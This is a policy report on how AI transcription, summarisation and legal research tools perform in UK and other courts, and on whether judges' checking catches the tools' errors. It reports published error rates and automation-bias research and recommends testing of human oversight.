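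General-purpose assistants such as Copilot are harder to classify, because the category depends on the purpose the provider intended, and Microsoft did not design Copilot specifically for judges. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A court administration in the EU that set up such an assistant to analyse evidence could therefore have to carry out the testing itself, even though it had not built the model and could not see its training data.

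## What published evaluations have found

By July 2026, only one of the seven AI tools that HMCTS runs or is developing had a published evaluation, a 2020 survey of lawyers about document-review software. That count comes from Sargeant's evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, which looked for studies of AI across the UK justice system. For the tools judges use, the nearest evidence comes from asylum caseworkers, civil servants, probation officers, the Irish courts and law students. These groups do different work from judges, and most used models that are now out of date.

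### The Nuffield Foundation's evidence review

Sargeant carried out a scoping review, which maps the evidence on a subject without calculating an average effect. In January 2026 Sargeant searched academic and legal databases and checked all 125 entries in the government's register of algorithmic tools. Contacts in public bodies, universities and charities suggested further sources. The review included only studies with empirical evidence, not purely legal or theoretical arguments. Forty-eight UK studies qualified, 22 of them from 2025. The review concentrates on administrative, civil and family justice, so it provides little evidence on the AI assistants planned for the Crown Court.

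Of the 45 tools Sargeant mapped, 27 were live, 12 were in pilots and 6 were at an exploratory stage. Seven had a published evaluation and one more had an evaluation in progress. Government bodies ran three of the published evaluations, academics ran three, and a supplier commissioned one.

None of the seven evaluations tested an AI tool with judges. Two covered asylum caseworkers. The rest covered Citizens Advice advisers, social workers, police witness statements, lawyers in business litigation, and a university chatbot on children's rights.

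The table lists the seven HMCTS tools.

| Tool | What it does | Stage in July 2026 | Published evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ListAssist | Schedules hearings | Live | None |
| eDiscovery | Helps lawyers review documents | Live | Survey of lawyers, 2020 |
| AI Transcription | Turns speech into text | Pilot | None |
| Court Forms Processing | Prepares cases from submitted forms | Pilot | None |
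| Knowledge Assistant | Answers questions from a collection of texts | Pilot | None |
| Case Management AI | Legal research | Exploratory | None |
| Document Anonymisation | Removes identifying details | Exploratory | None |

Rachael Mulheron conducted the 2020 survey while monitoring a pilot of new disclosure rules in the Business and Property Courts. Disclosure is the stage at which each side hands over relevant documents, and the software helps lawyers find them. About 85% of respondents said the software did not save costs, 71% said it increased the burden on the courts and 42% said it made disclosure less accurate. Sargeant warns that the respondents were self-selected and that Mulheron did not assess any one AI tool in isolation. Some of the lawyers may have been complaining about the new rules rather than the software.

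Sargeant's map relies on public information, which can be incomplete or out of date. It classes anonymisation tools as exploratory, although Birss had already described in April what judges thought of one. It has no separate entry for Microsoft Copilot, which every judge has. It lists the Ministry of Justice's "Secure AI Assistants" as a live tool mainly for legal research, again with no published evaluation. Sargeant also notes that an organisation may have assessed a tool without publishing the result.

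### Transcription

The government has described its tribunal transcription pilot favourably but has published few measurements. The Justice AI Unit reports that early results from the Immigration and Asylum Chamber show less administrative work and faster preparation of decisions, but gives no figures for either. In its 2025 action plan, the government called the early findings "encouraging", according to the Law Gazette.

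On 9 March 2026 Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told Parliament that the ministry had not published an estimate of how much time AI transcription of hearings would save. She said that the main reason for transcribing hearings was openness, and that evaluation of efficiency, quality and user experience would inform any decision to expand (Parallel Parliament, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, 2026).

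Probation officers use Justice Transcribe to take notes of their meetings with offenders. The Justice AI Unit reports that the tool cut note-taking time by 75% and that staff rated it 4.5 out of 5 on average. In October 2026 the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, published *Productivity improvement*, a case study of the tool. It estimates that the tool could save probation staff 450,000 hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News.

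These results are a weak guide to how AI transcription would perform in court. A probation meeting usually involves two people, and the officer who took part can correct the notes from memory, whereas a hearing may have six speakers and an interpreter. The probation figures also measure time and satisfaction rather than accuracy, and a transcript can save a great deal of time while containing unnoticed mistakes. In July, Sargeant could find no published details of how the ministry had run the probation pilot.

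Ireland's Courts Service tested the DAR AI Assistant, a €170,000 transcription system, on recordings from courthouses around the country because staff worried that it would struggle with strong accents and local expressions. People checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). The Courts Service gave the word error rate as 2.2% and said that poor audio caused far more trouble than accents.

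The two figures do not quite agree. An error count of 585 in 30,000 words is a rate of 1.95%, and more words would make it lower. The Courts Service may have averaged the rates for separate recordings, which would give more weight to short recordings with many errors. Either way, the rate is roughly four times the 0.5% that Crown Court contractors seem to be allowed. The sample is also too small to compare a dozen regional accents reliably, because 30,000 words is a little over three hours of speech at 9,000 words an hour.

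But the Irish system does not have to meet the contractors' standard, because the Courts Service does not intend it to replace official transcripts. Judges and staff will use it to find a passage in a long recording and then listen to the original, so an error rate of 2% matters much less. A judge who searches for "knife" will still find the exchange, and will hear whether the witness said "did" or "did not". The system was moving to a small live pilot in September 2026.

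Tailoring speech recognition software to the courtroom seems to make it more accurate. Sargeant describes a study by Saadany and colleagues (2025), who adapted a system using 139 hours of transcripts from the UK Supreme Court. Its word error rate was 9 percentage points lower than that of Amazon's general system and 8 points lower than that of OpenAI's widely used Whisper model. The Amazon system transcribed "my lady" as "melody" and "all rise" as "all right". Supreme Court hearings consist of legal argument, so this result does not show how accurately a tailored system would transcribe witnesses.

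Two studies of tools that, like Justice Transcribe, turn speech into finished documents found problems at the writing stage. In one, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) examined Hertfordshire Constabulary's trial of a tool that drafted witness statements. They found that the tool did not shorten the calls or the reports, because the time saved on drafting went on checking for invented content and repairing disjointed accounts.

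In the other, Bruff and Groves (2026) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers and senior staff in 17 local authorities. Almost all the social workers found the tools helpful, and some thought their workload had halved. Others reported that managers now expected longer and more detailed assessments, which used up the time saved. One tool had inserted references to suicidal thoughts that nobody had expressed. According to the New Law Journal, Brett Dixon of the Law Society cited this study when he called for careful research into Crown Court transcripts.

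Social workers' records can be used as evidence in family cases. In September, *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning that the tools were "impacting the integrity of written documents". A family judge who never uses AI may therefore still rely on its output, and the judiciary's approval process does not cover tools that councils buy.

### Summarising documents

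The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is the closest published test to a judge's use of summaries. It covers two tools for the caseworkers who decide asylum claims. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other searches for information about conditions in the claimant's country.

The Home Office ran the summarising pilot in two eight-week phases between May and October 2024. The first phase had 60 decision-makers with the tool and 15 without it, and the second had 45 with it and 15 without. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with the tool took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

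The participants recorded the times themselves, which the Home Office warns may have distorted the results. It chose the two offices because they were available, so they may not be typical. The comparison group still makes this better evidence than users' guesses about how long they would have taken without the tool.

Technical specialists reviewed the summaries before any decision-maker saw them, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. At that rate, a judge using the same tool without specialists would receive a faulty summary about once in every 11 cases. The Home Office does not separate false statements from omissions, or serious faults from trivial ones. The 23-minute figure covers only the decision-makers' time, not the specialists'.

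Even after this filtering, 23% of the 26 users who answered a survey, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. While 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. In the second phase, only six people replied, and the Home Office excluded their answers.

A common complaint was that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot simple. Some interviewees said the tool saved them little time because the references were missing. References would matter even more to a judge, who has to verify the output.

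The Home Office also put a sample of decisions through its internal quality check. A similar proportion passed with and without the tool, and none of the failures appeared to be connected with it. This is mildly encouraging, but the Home Office does not report the size of the sample, and a small one could easily have missed a modest fall in quality.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* identifies the model as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Sargeant does too. Current models are much better and would probably produce fewer faulty summaries of the same transcripts, but a new test would be needed to measure how many fewer. It is unclear whether the tool is in regular use. Sargeant lists it as live, but a minister said after the pilot, in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that the Home Office had not yet rolled it out.

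The time saving applies best to a judge who has already read the papers and wants a reminder before the hearing. Users in the pilot likewise described the summary as a refresher. The saving applies less well to a first reading, because the judge has to read the originals anyway. A court file also contains competing accounts in many formats, whereas an interview transcript is one person's account in question-and-answer form.

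The search tool saved more time, an average of 37 minutes per case. It was tested at different offices, on 270 cases with the tool and 214 without. It searched only the Home Office's country notes, and a legal research tool for judges would similarly need a closed collection of law. Users said that 82% of their queries produced enough information, but they might not have known if the tool had missed a relevant note.

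One experiment suggests that summaries may not be the best way to help a reader. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave private law tasks to 206 American law students. Those whose documents had important passages highlighted by AI finished 30% faster with no loss of quality, while AI summaries made no measurable difference. Highlighting also fits better than summaries with the English rule that judges must read the papers, because it keeps the reader in the original document.

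Testing AI tools one at a time can miss errors that compound when the tools are used in the same case. In an asylum case, for example, a Home Office AI summary might influence the refusal of a claim, and an AI transcript might then record the claimant's evidence on appeal. Each tool could have performed acceptably in its own pilot. According to Sargeant, the combined effect of several AI tools on a single case is largely unstudied.

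### General assistance

Sargeant found no published evaluation of how well Microsoft 365 Copilot works in the courts or the Ministry of Justice. The Department for Business and Trade has published an evaluation of its Copilot trial, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), which covers 1,000 licences from October to December 2024. The department gave about 70% of the licences to volunteers and allocated the rest at random.

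Licence holders kept a diary for a week, recording each task, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Of these, 82% came from volunteers. Satisfaction was high, at 72%.

The department sensibly adjusted the reported savings by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if somebody did not use Copilot's output, or did the task only because Copilot was available. This cut the average saving on summarising research from 1.6 hours to 0.8. After the adjustment, Copilot saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document, 0.7 on summarising or transcribing a meeting and 0.2 on writing an email.

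Two kinds of task took longer with Copilot. Scheduling took an average of 0.6 hours longer and generating images 0.5 hours longer, though these averages come from only 14 and 22 uses respectively. The image result is mostly due to the adjustment. People thought they were working faster, but many of the images were unnecessary or unused.

Because the diaries relied on people's own estimates, the department also watched six staff do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. An analyst then scored the results out of five, without knowing who had used Copilot.

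| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The summarising result is impressive and supports the diaries, but the data analysis result contradicts them. Diarists estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 2 hours on each data analysis task, or 0.6 hours after the Department for Business and Trade's adjustment. The people the department observed, however, were slower with Copilot and made more mistakes. With eleven participants across four tasks, differences in skill could explain much of the variation in the table, and the department treats it only as a supplement to the diaries.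 It is still a good reason to be careful with self-reported savings.

The department also asked whether people had come across false or misleading information that Copilot presented as fact. 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% were unsure, while most of the others did not answer. These figures reflect only errors people noticed, so they are not an error rate.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings made it more productive, but it had not set out to measure productivity and collected little data on it. Some staff spent the saved time on more valuable work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

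Interviewees thought Copilot suited jobs with a lot of administration and was less useful in legal and policy roles. One said of legal text that "it's important that every word is right". By this account, a leadership judge who needs minutes of a meeting would benefit more than a judge writing a judgment.

The trial also used the fuller version of Copilot, which only some judges have, and it could draw on the internet, which approved tools for judges may not do. Copilot then ran on OpenAI models from late 2024. Today's version probably drafts and summarises better, but the trial cannot show whether it now suits legal work.

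### Legal questions and legal writing

Tests of legal knowledge matter most for the planned Crown Court assistants, which would research the law. Few use English law. In one that does, Ribary and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to answer questions about insolvency in England and Wales. Sargeant reports that GPT-4 scored 21% on its own and 47% when connected to a collection of legal sources. The best version, which used the later GPT-4o, scored 55%. The system was particularly bad at finding cases. Only 24% of those it identified were right, and it found only a third of those it should have found.

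Specialist commercial products have also made mistakes. Magesh and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions about American law to three research tools that draw on legal databases. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave hallucinated answers to 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to 33%. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, disputed the result and said its product was about 90% accurate. Some errors would be hard to spot without reading the case. The tools sometimes presented a losing party's argument as the court's ruling, or cited a decision that a higher court had since overruled.

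To test whether AI helps people do legal work, Schwarcz and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 137 law students to work with a specialist legal tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview or without AI. Both tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of six tasks and improved quality on at least four. Students using o1-preview occasionally cited invented cases.

The weaker students benefited most. Choi and Schwarcz (2025) found a stronger version of this pattern in an earlier experiment. With AI, the lowest performers rose by about 45 percentile points, while the best fell by about 20. Judges have much more in common with the best students, so AI may help them less than the average gain suggests. But the students were answering exam questions with an older model, and a judge can choose when to use AI.

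Sargeant describes one field study of judges who routinely use a language model, conducted by Liu and Li (2024) in Shenzhen, China. The judge first reaches a decision, then the model drafts reasons for it and the judge revises them. The judges found this most useful in moderately complex cases, because they already had good templates for simple ones and the model was not capable enough for the hardest. The study is a poor guide to England and Wales, where the position statement does not allow AI to displace judicial reasoning.

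GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2023 and 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, and the best current ones would very probably make far fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the old error rates should not be used as estimates for a tool that a court buys in late 2026. Good results on American law may still overstate how well a tool would perform for English judges, because Sargeant reports that general-purpose models have invented authorities more often for UK jurisdictions and have often applied the law of the wrong country. Sargeant also notes that suppliers change their models so often that a favourable test does not stay valid for long.

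### What publishing the pilots would add

According to the position statement, the judiciary's own pilots shaped the safeguards. This is plausible, because the statement's rules on checking and data protection match questions the pilots examined. A pilot can also be useful without being published. For example, if three judges find that a tool skips handwritten notes, the developers can fix it the same week.

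Publication would help the judges who did not take part. A judge who knows that a tool tends to omit points from the end of long statements can concentrate on those pages, whereas a judge who has only heard that AI makes mistakes does not know where to look.

It would also let outsiders check the work. The Irish Courts Service released the number of errors as well as the percentage, so readers can see that the percentage looks slightly wrong. The Home Office disclosed that specialists removed 9% of the summaries first, which makes its figure of 23 minutes look less impressive.

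There are some reasonable objections to publishing test results. A detailed account of how a tool responds to hidden text could help a dishonest litigant, so the judiciary should keep some security tests private. Journalists or ministers might quote figures from a small pilot as if they were firm, and the best protection against this is to publish the sample size next to the result. Case papers are often confidential, but error counts need not reveal anything about a case.

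Sargeant recommends quick, repeated tests for lower-stakes internal tools, and independent evaluation before AI is used in ways that directly affect someone's rights or the outcome of their case. The quick tests would take little work. The Home Office published its note, which is only a few pages long, about four months after its pilots ended. A similar note from the judiciary could give the tool's name and version, the number of documents tested, the errors found and the time judges spent checking.

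## Whether checking by judges catches the errors

Even a well-tested tool makes mistakes, and the judiciary relies on the judge who uses it to catch them. Under the position statement, as Rose quotes it, the responsible judicial office holder must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and "remains fully accountable".

Press reports of the statement do not define the three verbs, but the verbs naturally describe different tasks. A judge reviews a summary by reading it for anything odd, verifies it by comparing it with the documents, and approves it by deciding that it is fit to use. Verifying could take an hour, compared with perhaps two minutes for reviewing and approving. A judge who verified only some summaries would breach the policy, because it covers "every" one.

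The guidance adds that judges "must always read the underlying documents". This rule is essential for catching omissions, but a judge could read the documents and approve the summary days later without comparing the two. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges to take care that a summary is accurate, but does not explain how.

### Checking a summary, a transcript and a redacted judgment

Suppose a cyclist sues a van driver, and an AI tool summarises her 12-page witness statement. The judge can spot some errors from the summary alone, such as an accident dated 31 June. Other errors look plausible, such as a claim that the driver "admitted he was not looking" when the cyclist wrote only that he told her he hadn't seen her. To catch these, the judge has to check each claim in the summary against the passage it came from.

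That check works from the summary back to the statement, so it doesn't reveal anything the summary leaves out. If the cyclist mentions on page 9 that she had drunk two glasses of wine, and the summary omits it, the judge can find the omission only by reading the statement, noting the important points and looking for each one in the summary. A shift of emphasis is even harder to catch, because every sentence in the summary may be accurate. The judge could decide which points matter most before reading the summary, and then see where the tool put them.

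Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, say that improving such a summary by hand requires exhaustive cross-checking. A deposition is a record of sworn testimony taken before trial, and the nine in their study averaged about 3,760 lines each. Their prototype lists the facts in a deposition, with page and line references, and marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary. In one example, a summary mentioned a $10 million life insurance policy, but the passage it cited gave the amount without mentioning life insurance.

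The prototype is a demonstration, not a trial of whether lawyers catch more errors with it. It uses a language model to list the facts, so if the model leaves the wine on page 9 off the list, the prototype will not flag that the summary omits it.

Legal propositions also need to be compared with their source. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), American public defenders said misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One found that commercial research tools often cited real cases for principles the cases did not support, and that the answers sounded reasonable until the lawyer read the cases.

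A judge reading a transcript can spot nonsense, such as "melody" for "my lady", but not a plausible mistake, such as "fifty" for "fifteen". The practical way to catch plausible mistakes is to play back the recording of every passage the judge intends to quote or rely on. This won't reveal an answer the software dropped entirely, because the transcript has no passage to check. A judge who heard the evidence may remember the answer or have a note of it, but an appeal judge would have to listen to the whole recording, which takes as long as the hearing did.

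A transcript can't be checked against the recording if nobody kept the recording. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) raises this problem with the AI transcripts that social workers make of their meetings. The original audio is not kept, so a social worker who gives evidence months later may have little to check the transcript against.

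In a redacted judgment, by contrast, the most dangerous error is a detail the tool failed to remove, which is still on the page. The judge can find a leftover name by reading the output alone, but has to consider what a neighbour or relative would know to notice that a village and a job together identify a family. The judge still needs the original to check whether the tool removed too much. Someone should also test the electronic file, because a black box drawn over a name may leave text underneath that anyone can copy.

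### Automation bias and anchoring

People often check a machine's work less carefully than they intend to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A judge with this bias might accept the driver's supposed admission even after reading the cyclist's own words.

The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The participants were not judges, but a judge faces a similar choice between approving a summary with one click and searching 50 pages to correct it. The bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Making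 judges fully accountable may therefore help, but it doesn't make omissions easier to spot.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one sees, even after considering the evidence, and it affects judges too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites several studies of anchoring in court, including one by Englich and colleagues (2006). German legal professionals in that study rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a low one chose about five.

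*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' estimates, measures automation bias as new errors that appear when a person receives AI advice, and anchoring as a shift from the person's own first estimate towards the AI's. A judge could therefore correct every factual error in an AI summary and still be anchored by it. For example, if the summary opens with the claimant's figure of £40,000, the judge's award could end up closer to that figure than it otherwise would have.

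The judiciary's guidance covers bias in a tool's training data but does not mention either of these effects on the person using it. *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, published by Texas Bar Practice, warns about both by name, and also about confirmation bias, where people accept an AI answer because it fits what they already think. The English guidance could cover all three in a paragraph.

### Experiments with law students and judges

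The most relevant recent experiment comes from Los Angeles, where the Superior Court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. A court can give default judgment when the defendant does not respond, so often nobody points out mistakes in the claim. The court's research attorneys check more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes per case.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant for this work. It recommends whether a case meets each requirement and links the recommendation to highlighted quotations from the file. The software confirms that each quotation appears in the file before it writes the explanation.

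The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each with or without the assistant. The students had up to 10 minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster.

Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes. But on every kind of requirement where the assistant erred, they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right. The gains from correct recommendations outweighed these losses. On one requirement, whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, the assistant alone was 93% accurate and the students using it were 91% accurate, so human review may have made the result slightly worse.

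The results also show how many defects careful reviewers miss. The figures for each requirement add up to 89 defects in the reviews. Unaided students missed 22 of them (25%), and students with the assistant missed 14 (16%). The court itself had done worse. Worledge and colleagues took a random sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects serious enough to have prevented judgment.

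This is good evidence that AI can improve a legal check, but only for checks like this one, where each requirement had a fairly clear answer and the assistant showed users where to look. A judge reviewing a summary has to notice missing points and misleading emphasis, often without a checklist. The students were also new to the work. Experienced judges might catch more errors, or they might check less carefully once the task became routine.

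In Shenzhen, China, judges decide a case first and a language model then drafts the reasons, so the judges have to check much more than a summary. Liu and Li (2025) argue in *How do judges use large language models?* that this pattern is typical and will remain stable.

If a judge decides a case before asking a language model to draft the reasons, the model's text cannot anchor the initial decision. But judges sometimes discover while writing their reasons that they cannot justify a decision, and having a model write them removes that check. The model can produce fluent reasons for either side. The judge then reviews an argument for a conclusion he or she has already reached, which is when confirmation bias is most likely.

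The Shenzhen judges also have less time to check. Each handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before (Zheng 2026, *South China Morning Post*). Over about 250 working days, that is a rise from two cases a day to three. The court credits its AI system for the increase, but these figures don't measure whether the judges caught the model's errors.

### How many errors remain

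A simple formula gives the share of outputs that are still wrong after a judge has checked them:

residual error rate = tool's error rate × share of errors missed on review

The Home Office's asylum pilot provides an old but real figure for the tool's error rate. Specialists removed 9% of its summaries as inaccurate or incomplete. Nobody has published the share of errors that English judges miss. The Los Angeles students can stand in for the judges, although they were looking for defects in court papers rather than in AI summaries. With the assistant, the students missed 16% of defects overall, ranging from 3% for the date of the last payment to 50% for the ownership history of the debt, where there were only six defects to find.

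The table shows how many faulty summaries would remain in every 10,000. The second column of results is for a hypothetical better tool that gets only 1% of summaries wrong.

| Share of errors missed | Tool wrong in 9% of summaries | Tool wrong in 1% of summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 27 | 3 |
| 16% | 144 | 16 |
| 50% | 450 | 50 |
| 100% (no checking) | 900 | 100 |

Checking at the students' average level removes most of the weaker tool's errors but leaves 144 faulty summaries. The better tool would leave 100 without any checking. Choosing a good tool can matter more than checking a poor one. This is a reason for the steering group not to treat human review as a substitute for accuracy.

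The share of errors that judges miss also depends on the error rate, because a judge who has read 200 faultless summaries may check the next one less carefully. If the error rate fell from 9% to 1% but the share missed rose from 16% to 50%, the number of faulty summaries that judges missed would fall from 144 to 50 per 10,000. With equally careful checking, it would have fallen to 16.

The share of errors missed also depends on what the judge compares the summary with. If half of a tool's errors are omissions, a judge who reads only the summary will miss at least half of the errors, however carefully they read it.

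### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Thorough checking is slow, which leads to an obvious objection to using the tools at all. Magesh and colleagues, whom Sargeant quotes, put it as a dilemma for lawyers who use AI research tools. They can verify every proposition by hand and lose much of the time they hoped to save, or they can accept risks they do not fully understand. A second formula helps to test the objection:

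net time saved = time without the tool − (time using the tool + time checking it)

In the Home Office pilot, reviewing an interview transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose a judge would spend 45 of the 72 minutes reading and 27 writing a note, and that a tool takes one minute to produce a summary containing 25 claims. Finding the source of each claim takes 20 seconds if the summary gives page references and one minute if it doesn't.

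| How the judge works | Total time | Net time saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the transcript, then checks 25 claims without references | 71 min | 1 min |
| Reads the transcript, then checks 25 claims with references | 54 min | 18 min |
| Checks 25 claims with references but does not read the transcript | 9 min | 63 min |

The objection holds for the first judge, who has gained almost nothing and still has to correct any mistakes, but not for the second, who uses the checked summary instead of writing a note from scratch. Under the guidance, the second judge saves time on writing but not on reading, so the saving cannot exceed the 27 minutes the note would have taken.

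Supporters of the tools can also reply that a summary is a useful guide to the papers, even though it cannot replace them. A judge who knows the main issues can look for what bears on them and slow down where the accounts conflict. The Los Angeles experiment gives this some support, since checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. The assistant saved about a third of the time on requirements where students had to search several pages for a fact, such as the last payment date, but only 7% when the relevant document was easy to find.

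But a guide also influences what the reader expects to find, so this way of working saves time at some risk of anchoring. The table also shows that a judge who breaks the rule saves by far the most time, and nobody else can easily tell whether a judge has read a transcript. If a court expected AI to save an hour per file, it would unintentionally be relying on judges not reading the evidence.

### The missing test of human oversight

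Officials and senior judges treat human oversight as the main safeguard. But up to July 2026, when Sargeant's review was published, it had found no evaluation of an AI tool in use in the UK justice system that examined whether human oversight is effective, well calibrated or sustainable. Oversight is well calibrated when people trust a tool about as much as its accuracy deserves. The judiciary's pilots tested how much human checking the tools need, but the results are not public.

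The Home Office came closest to testing this when it asked its asylum caseworkers whether they relied too much on the tools. None of the caseworkers interviewed about the summaries thought the summaries had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because people may not notice when a summary influences them. The Home Office acknowledged that the answers were self-reported, and that it would need to keep monitoring for over-reliance if it introduced the tools fully.

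Judges may also get worse at checking as they come to rely on AI. Solovey and colleagues (2025), whose study Sargeant describes, interviewed 12 UK judges, from the County Court to the Supreme Court. The judges feared that relying on AI summaries or draft reasoning could erode their core analytical skills, especially in the lower courts. A judge needs those skills to notice that a summary has missed the point. Interviews with 12 volunteers cannot show how widespread the concern is, but it would be sensible to repeat any test of checking after judges have used a tool for a year or two.

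A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could take closed cases, plant known errors in the AI summaries and ask judges to check them under normal time limits. The proportion of planted errors that judges failed to find would be the figure missing from the residual error calculation. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The test should include omissions as well as invented facts, and compare judges who read the file first with judges who start with the summary.

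The same method could show which design helps judges most. Sargeant summarises a study of 24 Chinese lawyers by Zeng and colleagues (2025), who changed a contract review tool so that it displayed its confidence, compared clauses with templates and let lawyers interact with its recommendations. The lawyers then made more accurate decisions. Clickable page references would be an obvious feature to test with judges.

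### Training

The Judicial College, which trains judges, will continue to offer in-person and online sessions, guidance and recorded materials on AI, according to Scottish Legal News.

Its report does not give the number of judges who have attended or indicate whether judges must attend before using an approved tool. It is also unclear whether the sessions cover automation bias or give judges practice at finding errors. Training everyone would be a large job, because most judicial office holders are magistrates, who are unpaid volunteers and may sit for only a couple of weeks a year, and many judges work part-time.

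A large experiment in Pakistan suggests that the content of training matters. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course.

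The specific training increased use of the assistant fourfold compared with the general course. It also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and fewer open-ended legal queries, whose answers take more work to verify. Districts with a typical share of these trained judges resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

The fall in appeals is reassuring but does not show that judges caught the assistant's errors. A mistake appears in the figures only if a party notices it and can afford to appeal. The change in use is more directly relevant to England and Wales because it suggests that training can steer judges towards tasks they can check. The Judicial College could test whether its own training improves checking by giving judges a summary with planted errors before the sessions and another afterwards.

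## What parties can find out and how they can object

The parties know the case papers best, so they are the most likely to notice a mistake in an AI summary. But they rarely see the summary, and the judge does not usually have to tell them it exists.

### What judges have to disclose

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises judges that they are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. This wording allows exceptions, so a judge may still decide that a particular case calls for an explanation.

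The position statement does not appear to change this. Rose quotes a commitment to "transparency, to maintain public confidence and uphold open justice", but the statement mainly guides senior judges in their work with officials. Publishing general information about the tools could therefore satisfy the commitment. Scottish Legal News mentions no duty to tell the parties when a judge has used AI in their case.

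Some judges tell the parties anyway, as McNall did in *VP Evans*. In the case of the injured baby, Judge Hesford attached the AI versions to her judgment. According to the Transparency Project, a note at the head of the judgment named the secure judicial Copilot and said she had attached them "specifically to show how useful AI can be when carefully used".

These voluntary disclosures are probably not typical, because judges are more likely to mention a use that went well. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), which presents Sargeant's findings, notes that judges' informal use of AI happens outside any pilot process. Nobody outside the judiciary can tell how many judgments began with an AI summary.

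### The case for and against telling the parties

Defenders of the rule usually compare AI to a judicial assistant, a junior lawyer who helps a judge with research and notes. A judge need not disclose an assistant's note, because the judge takes responsibility for the decision and gives reasons that the parties can challenge. The losing party can appeal against unsound reasons without knowing about the note, and how the judge prepared matters little if the reasons are sound.

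Disclosure could also make litigation more expensive. A losing party who learned that the judge had used Copilot might demand the prompts, then the answers, then an explanation of each correction. In response, judges might avoid a useful tool or add the same uninformative sentence about AI to every judgment.

The comparison between an AI tool and a judge's assistant has two weaknesses. An assistant works for the judge, but a government department that is a party to the case may have configured the tool. An assistant's mistakes also affect only the assistant's own cases, while a tool used across the country can make the same mistake in hundreds of cases, and each losing party will see only one. If 50 parties knew that the same tool had summarised their papers, the lawyers could compare cases and find the repeated mistake.

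Bias is especially hard to see in a single case. If a tool tended to describe women's evidence as "emotional" and men's as "firm", a woman reading the judgment in her case could not tell whether the description reflected the tool's bias or the judge's own view of her. In *Counsel* magazine, the barrister Sophie Mitchell asks how gender bias might arise when judges use AI, and calls for urgent debate.

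A judge could disclose the use of AI without handing over every prompt. The judge could state in one sentence that AI produced a summary of the witness statements and that the judge read the originals. If AI produced a chronology, the judge could send it to both sides before the hearing. They would correct disputed dates quickly, which would give the judge a better document. Sharing a summary would be harder if it revealed the judge's provisional thinking, but a list of dated events should not reveal any.

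### The stricter rule for witnesses and experts

Witnesses may soon have to disclose more about AI than judges do. The Civil Justice Council's final report on the use of AI to prepare court documents, published on 29 October 2026, recommends different rules for evidence and for legal argument (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026).

Witnesses of fact, who describe what they saw or did, would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. The aim is to keep the evidence in the witness's own words. Expert witnesses, such as surveyors and doctors, could use AI but would have to describe how they used it in enough detail for the other side and the court to test their evidence.

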